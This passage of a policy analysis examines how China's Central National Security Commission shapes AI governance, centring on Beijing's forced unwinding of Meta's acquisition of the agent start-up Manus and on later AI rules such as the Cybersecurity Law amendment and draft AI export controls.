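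The two concerns also overlap more than the dispute suggests. An AI agent that disabled a power grid would threaten both the Party and the public, so even an official who cared only about Party rule would have good reason to prevent it. The two readings would imply different decisions about a safety measure that protected the public but either did nothing for the Party or weakened its control of information. No official text discusses such a measure.

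### The American calls to slow down

The day before Chen's article appeared, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a blog post that AI capabilities were outpacing safeguards. He proposed coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for slower development of the most advanced AI.

Accounts differ on how Beijing responded to US calls to slow AI development. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, wrote that Beijing had dismissed them. Bloomberg found no mention of the calls in Chen's article and no sign that he had timed it as a reply. Le Grand Continent described Chinese leaders and technology executives as reticent on the whole subject. If Beijing did dismiss the calls, it did so outside Chen's article.

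Official thinking gives Beijing several reasons for reluctance. Chen's article calls AI the main arena of global technological competition, and the doctrine treats falling behind as a danger. A plan for coordination among democracies would also leave China out and could look much like the controls in Chen's fourth risk. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that China fears others may use "security" to restrict its technological development. Donald Trump gave that fear some support when, asked about the proposed slowdown, he said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way.

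Narrower cooperation may still be possible. Sun thought both governments were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks. AFP named common safety evaluations and alert systems for emergencies as possible areas of work, but warned that rivalry might undermine them. Either measure would address the sort of incident Wang described without requiring China to slow down.

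## How a security judgement reaches regulators and companies

No published law lets the Central National Security Commission fine a company, cancel a merger or ban a product. If it concludes that something endangers national security, a ministry or regulator has to use its own powers to act on that conclusion. Reporters have so far traced such a conclusion to the commission in only one AI case, Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus.

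### The Manus case

Manus makes an AI agent that plans and carries out multistep tasks. The Beijing company Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025, and demand was so high that people resold invitation codes, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*. The next month Butterfly Effect reportedly raised about $75 million in a round led by the American venture fund Benchmark. It then moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China.

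Official statements cover only part of what happened next. The rest comes from people who spoke to the Financial Times without giving their names.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June or July 2025 | Manus moves to Singapore | Undisputed, though accounts differ on the month |
| 29 December 2025 | Manus announces its sale to Meta | Company statement |
| Soon afterwards | The commission calls the deal "conspiratorial" | Financial Times, two unnamed people |
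| 8 January 2026 | The commerce ministry announces a review | Official statement |
| March 2026 | Officials question two founders and bar them from leaving China | Financial Times, three unnamed people |
| 27 April 2026 | The foreign investment review office orders the parties to undo the deal | Official statement |

Neither company published the price, which most reports put at about $2 billion. Meta said Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China. This may have reassured Washington, but to Beijing it meant that a successful Chinese product was leaving for good.

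The commission reportedly described Meta's $2bn purchase of Manus as a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. The two people behind this account learned of the verdict later, according to OODA Loop's *Inside China's probe of Meta's 'conspiratorial' $2bn Manus deal*, which summarises a newspaper report, so their knowledge may be second-hand. It also reports that the commission's reports usually go straight to senior Party leaders. According to another summary, The Decoder's *Beijing brands Meta's Manus acquisition as "conspiratorial"*, the assessment triggered a review by several agencies. The Party has neither published the assessment nor confirmed that it exists.

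He Yadong, a commerce ministry spokesman, made the first official comment at a press briefing, which Liao (2026) dates to 8 January in *China to Look Into Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*. Without mentioning national security, he said the ministry and "relevant departments" would check whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment.

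In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials asked them about possible breaches of foreign direct investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The questions suggest that the investigation had already moved away from export licences, which had seemed most important in January.

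The one-sentence order of 27 April came from the office in the planning agency that reviews foreign investment for security. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the office prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to revoke it. The order did not name Meta or give reasons. Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry", according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

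### The choice of legal tool

The agencies had several laws to choose from, each administered by a different body. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* explains that the planning agency leads the review of Chinese investment abroad, the commerce ministry licenses technology exports, and the Cyberspace Administration of China assesses transfers of data out of the country. Mergers can also involve the antitrust regulator. A coordinating body is useful in a case like this because no single agency covers a company's technology, data, staff and ownership.

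To block Meta's acquisition of Manus, the government used the Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since 2021, rather than the export controls many lawyers had expected. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* called this the first public use of the mechanism. The planning agency and the commerce ministry jointly lead the review. Under the Measures, a foreign investor must file before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field such as key technologies or important internet services. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that "control" includes material influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, even without majority ownership.

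A case can go through a preliminary review of 15 working days, a general review of 30 and a special review of 60, which officials may extend. Officials can clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If they prohibit a deal that has already closed, they can order the buyer to sell the shares or restore the situation before the deal. A lawyer told state media that Meta and Manus had not filed for review.

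It is unclear whether the Measures covered this deal, because they apply to investment within China and Meta had bought a company based in Singapore. State media argued that reviewers should look past the corporate structure to where the technology, engineers and data originated. Zhou, a partner at the Beijing law firm JunHe, also expects regulators to put substance before form. But the planning agency has not published its reasoning, so other start-ups with Chinese founders cannot tell how much activity in China would bring them under the same rule.

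Trivium China also doubted that Beijing could enforce the order, since both companies were outside China. The reported exit bans may have mattered more than the text of the Measures. Although a review office in Beijing has little power over a Singapore company, it can put considerable pressure on founders who cannot leave China and on investors who do most of their business there.

### How much the reported verdict explains

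The Financial Times published its report while the agencies were still reviewing the deal. The order that followed was about as severe as the word "conspiratorial" suggests, and the public justification also resembles the reported verdict. In Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*, a digest of the official commentary, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster accuses Manus of using Chinese resources to grow, repackaging itself as Singaporean and selling to foreign capital to get round Chinese regulation. None of the commentary in the digest mentions the commission.

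This makes the newspaper's account believable, but it does not show that the commission determined the result. Cui Fan, a well-known trade lawyer, had publicly called for an investigation before the commerce ministry said anything. The ministries had their own reasons to object and might well have blocked the deal without instructions from above.

The verdict better explains how hard the agencies acted. In January, Geopolitechs wrote that China might not penalise Manus at all, because the company seemed to have left the country completely. The Financial Times also reported that some officials worried about frightening the technology sector. A judgement from a body chaired by Xi would have considerably strengthened the case for acting against the deal. If so, the commission settled that the deal was a security threat, and the agencies still had to work out what they could lawfully do about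 it.

### What happened to the deal

Meta complied, and from the start of June 2026 it shut Manus and its staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that the founders were then looking for $1 billion towards a buyback. A week later The Information, a technology news site, reported that Manus's early investors, including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, had a $2 billion plan to buy the company back. The Business Times also carried that report in *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

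On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) quotes the company's statement that, to meet "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", it would delete some user data generated since 29 December, when the Meta deal was announced. By early September the founding team was running the company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

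The Financial Times reported in August that Beijing planned to lift the travel bans, according to Executive Digest's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). In October, unnamed sources told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that both founders could travel again and that Xiao had recently been in Singapore. The authorities never announced the bans or their end, but Lianhe Zaobao's reporting makes it more likely that the bans were real.

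On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced new funding of more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) put the company's value at $4 billion, twice what Meta had reportedly paid. A person close to the deal told the newspaper that Tencent, HSG and others had bought the shares back from Meta, and that Chinese capital now dominated the ownership. Manus has kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised that day were in Beijing.

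The founders and investors therefore did quite well, which makes the case a weaker deterrent. A start-up considering the same route would still have to expect months of uncertainty and possibly a travel ban. Geopolitechs points out that most of the review system's influence comes earlier, when companies sound out regulators and then change or abandon a deal. These cases are hard to count because they produce no public order.

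### Who writes ordinary AI rules

Government agencies, rather than the commission, issue China's everyday AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which require security assessments and algorithm filings for services that could influence public opinion. The six included the planning agency and the police ministry but not the Ministry of State Security. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies required providers to label AI-generated content.

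Four further measures have followed the 2024 Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight.

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It places no specific duty on AI developers and sets no penalty for them, so regulators still need detailed rules to put it into effect. The article seems to have been added during the legislature's review, because the drafts the Cyberspace Administration published for comment did not contain it. It is not publicly known who proposed it.

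Another addition to the same law is more clearly connected to the commission. Article 3 now requires cybersecurity work to follow the Party's leadership and implement the holistic national security concept. Officials are therefore supposed to read the AI article according to the commission's doctrine, though there is no evidence that the commission helped write the article.

On 29 June 2026 the State Council discussed tiered safety supervision of AI, under which riskier systems face stricter oversight. The AI Safety Governance Framework already included a voluntary grading scheme, and the State Council's interest makes a binding one more likely. No public evidence links the meeting to the commission. But Li Qiang sits on both the State Council and the commission, and could carry a priority from one to the other without leaving a public record.

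A comprehensive AI law has made less progress. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but its 2025 plan included only a general commitment to work on legislation for AI's healthy development. In September 2026, Chen Yixin called in a journal for lawmakers to move faster, which implies that the law was still unfinished. This is the closest a security official has visibly come to influencing AI legislation, though such a request is weak evidence of power over the legislature. Three years of delay would be surprising if the commission had made an AI law a priority.

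The fourth measure, and the most interesting in light of Manus, is a set of export controls on 23 AI technologies that the government proposed on 16 October 2026. Some of these technologies involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

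These controls would let the ministry deal with a company like Manus before it left China, when its engineers first tried to move the technology abroad. No public source shows that the commission asked for the controls. The order of events is consistent with the draft turning the commission's judgement on Manus into a general rule, but the commerce ministry had cited technology export rules in its first statement on Manus, and any competent ministry would have noticed the gap on its own.

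### Steering from above or rare intervention

Some evidence supports the view that the commission steers AI policy. It put AI on its agenda in 2023, before the Central Committee called for oversight, and its doctrine is now part of the Cybersecurity Law. RAND, the American research organisation, says that China's technology and industrial policy has become more centralised and more closely linked to security under Xi. After the Manus order, Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Nanyang Technological University, said in the university's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) that Beijing was prepared to "securitise the AI space".

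But most of this is evidence of Party control, which the Party also exercises through other bodies. The Cyberspace Administration shares its staff with the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi also chairs. IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, describes the Central Science and Technology Commission, founded in 2023, as one way the leadership tightened its command of research. An AI rule that reflects Xi's wishes could have come through either of these bodies without passing through the Central National Security Commission.

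The known rules better fit the other view, that the commission intervenes in rare cases and leaves the rest to regulators. The agencies that issue these rules have their own staff, legal powers and technical committees. Unlike a labelling standard for generated images, Manus was also the sort of problem that a coordinating body exists to handle, because it was urgent, involved the United States and cut across several ministries' responsibilities.

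Such judgements may not be rare. Outsiders know of the one on Manus only because two people talked to a newspaper about a deal that was already famous. The commission may have judged other AI companies without any press coverage, and outsiders would be unlikely to learn of a warning that stopped a sale before it was announced. There is good evidence that regulators write the ordinary rules, since their names are on them, but much less evidence of how often the commission tells them what to worry about.
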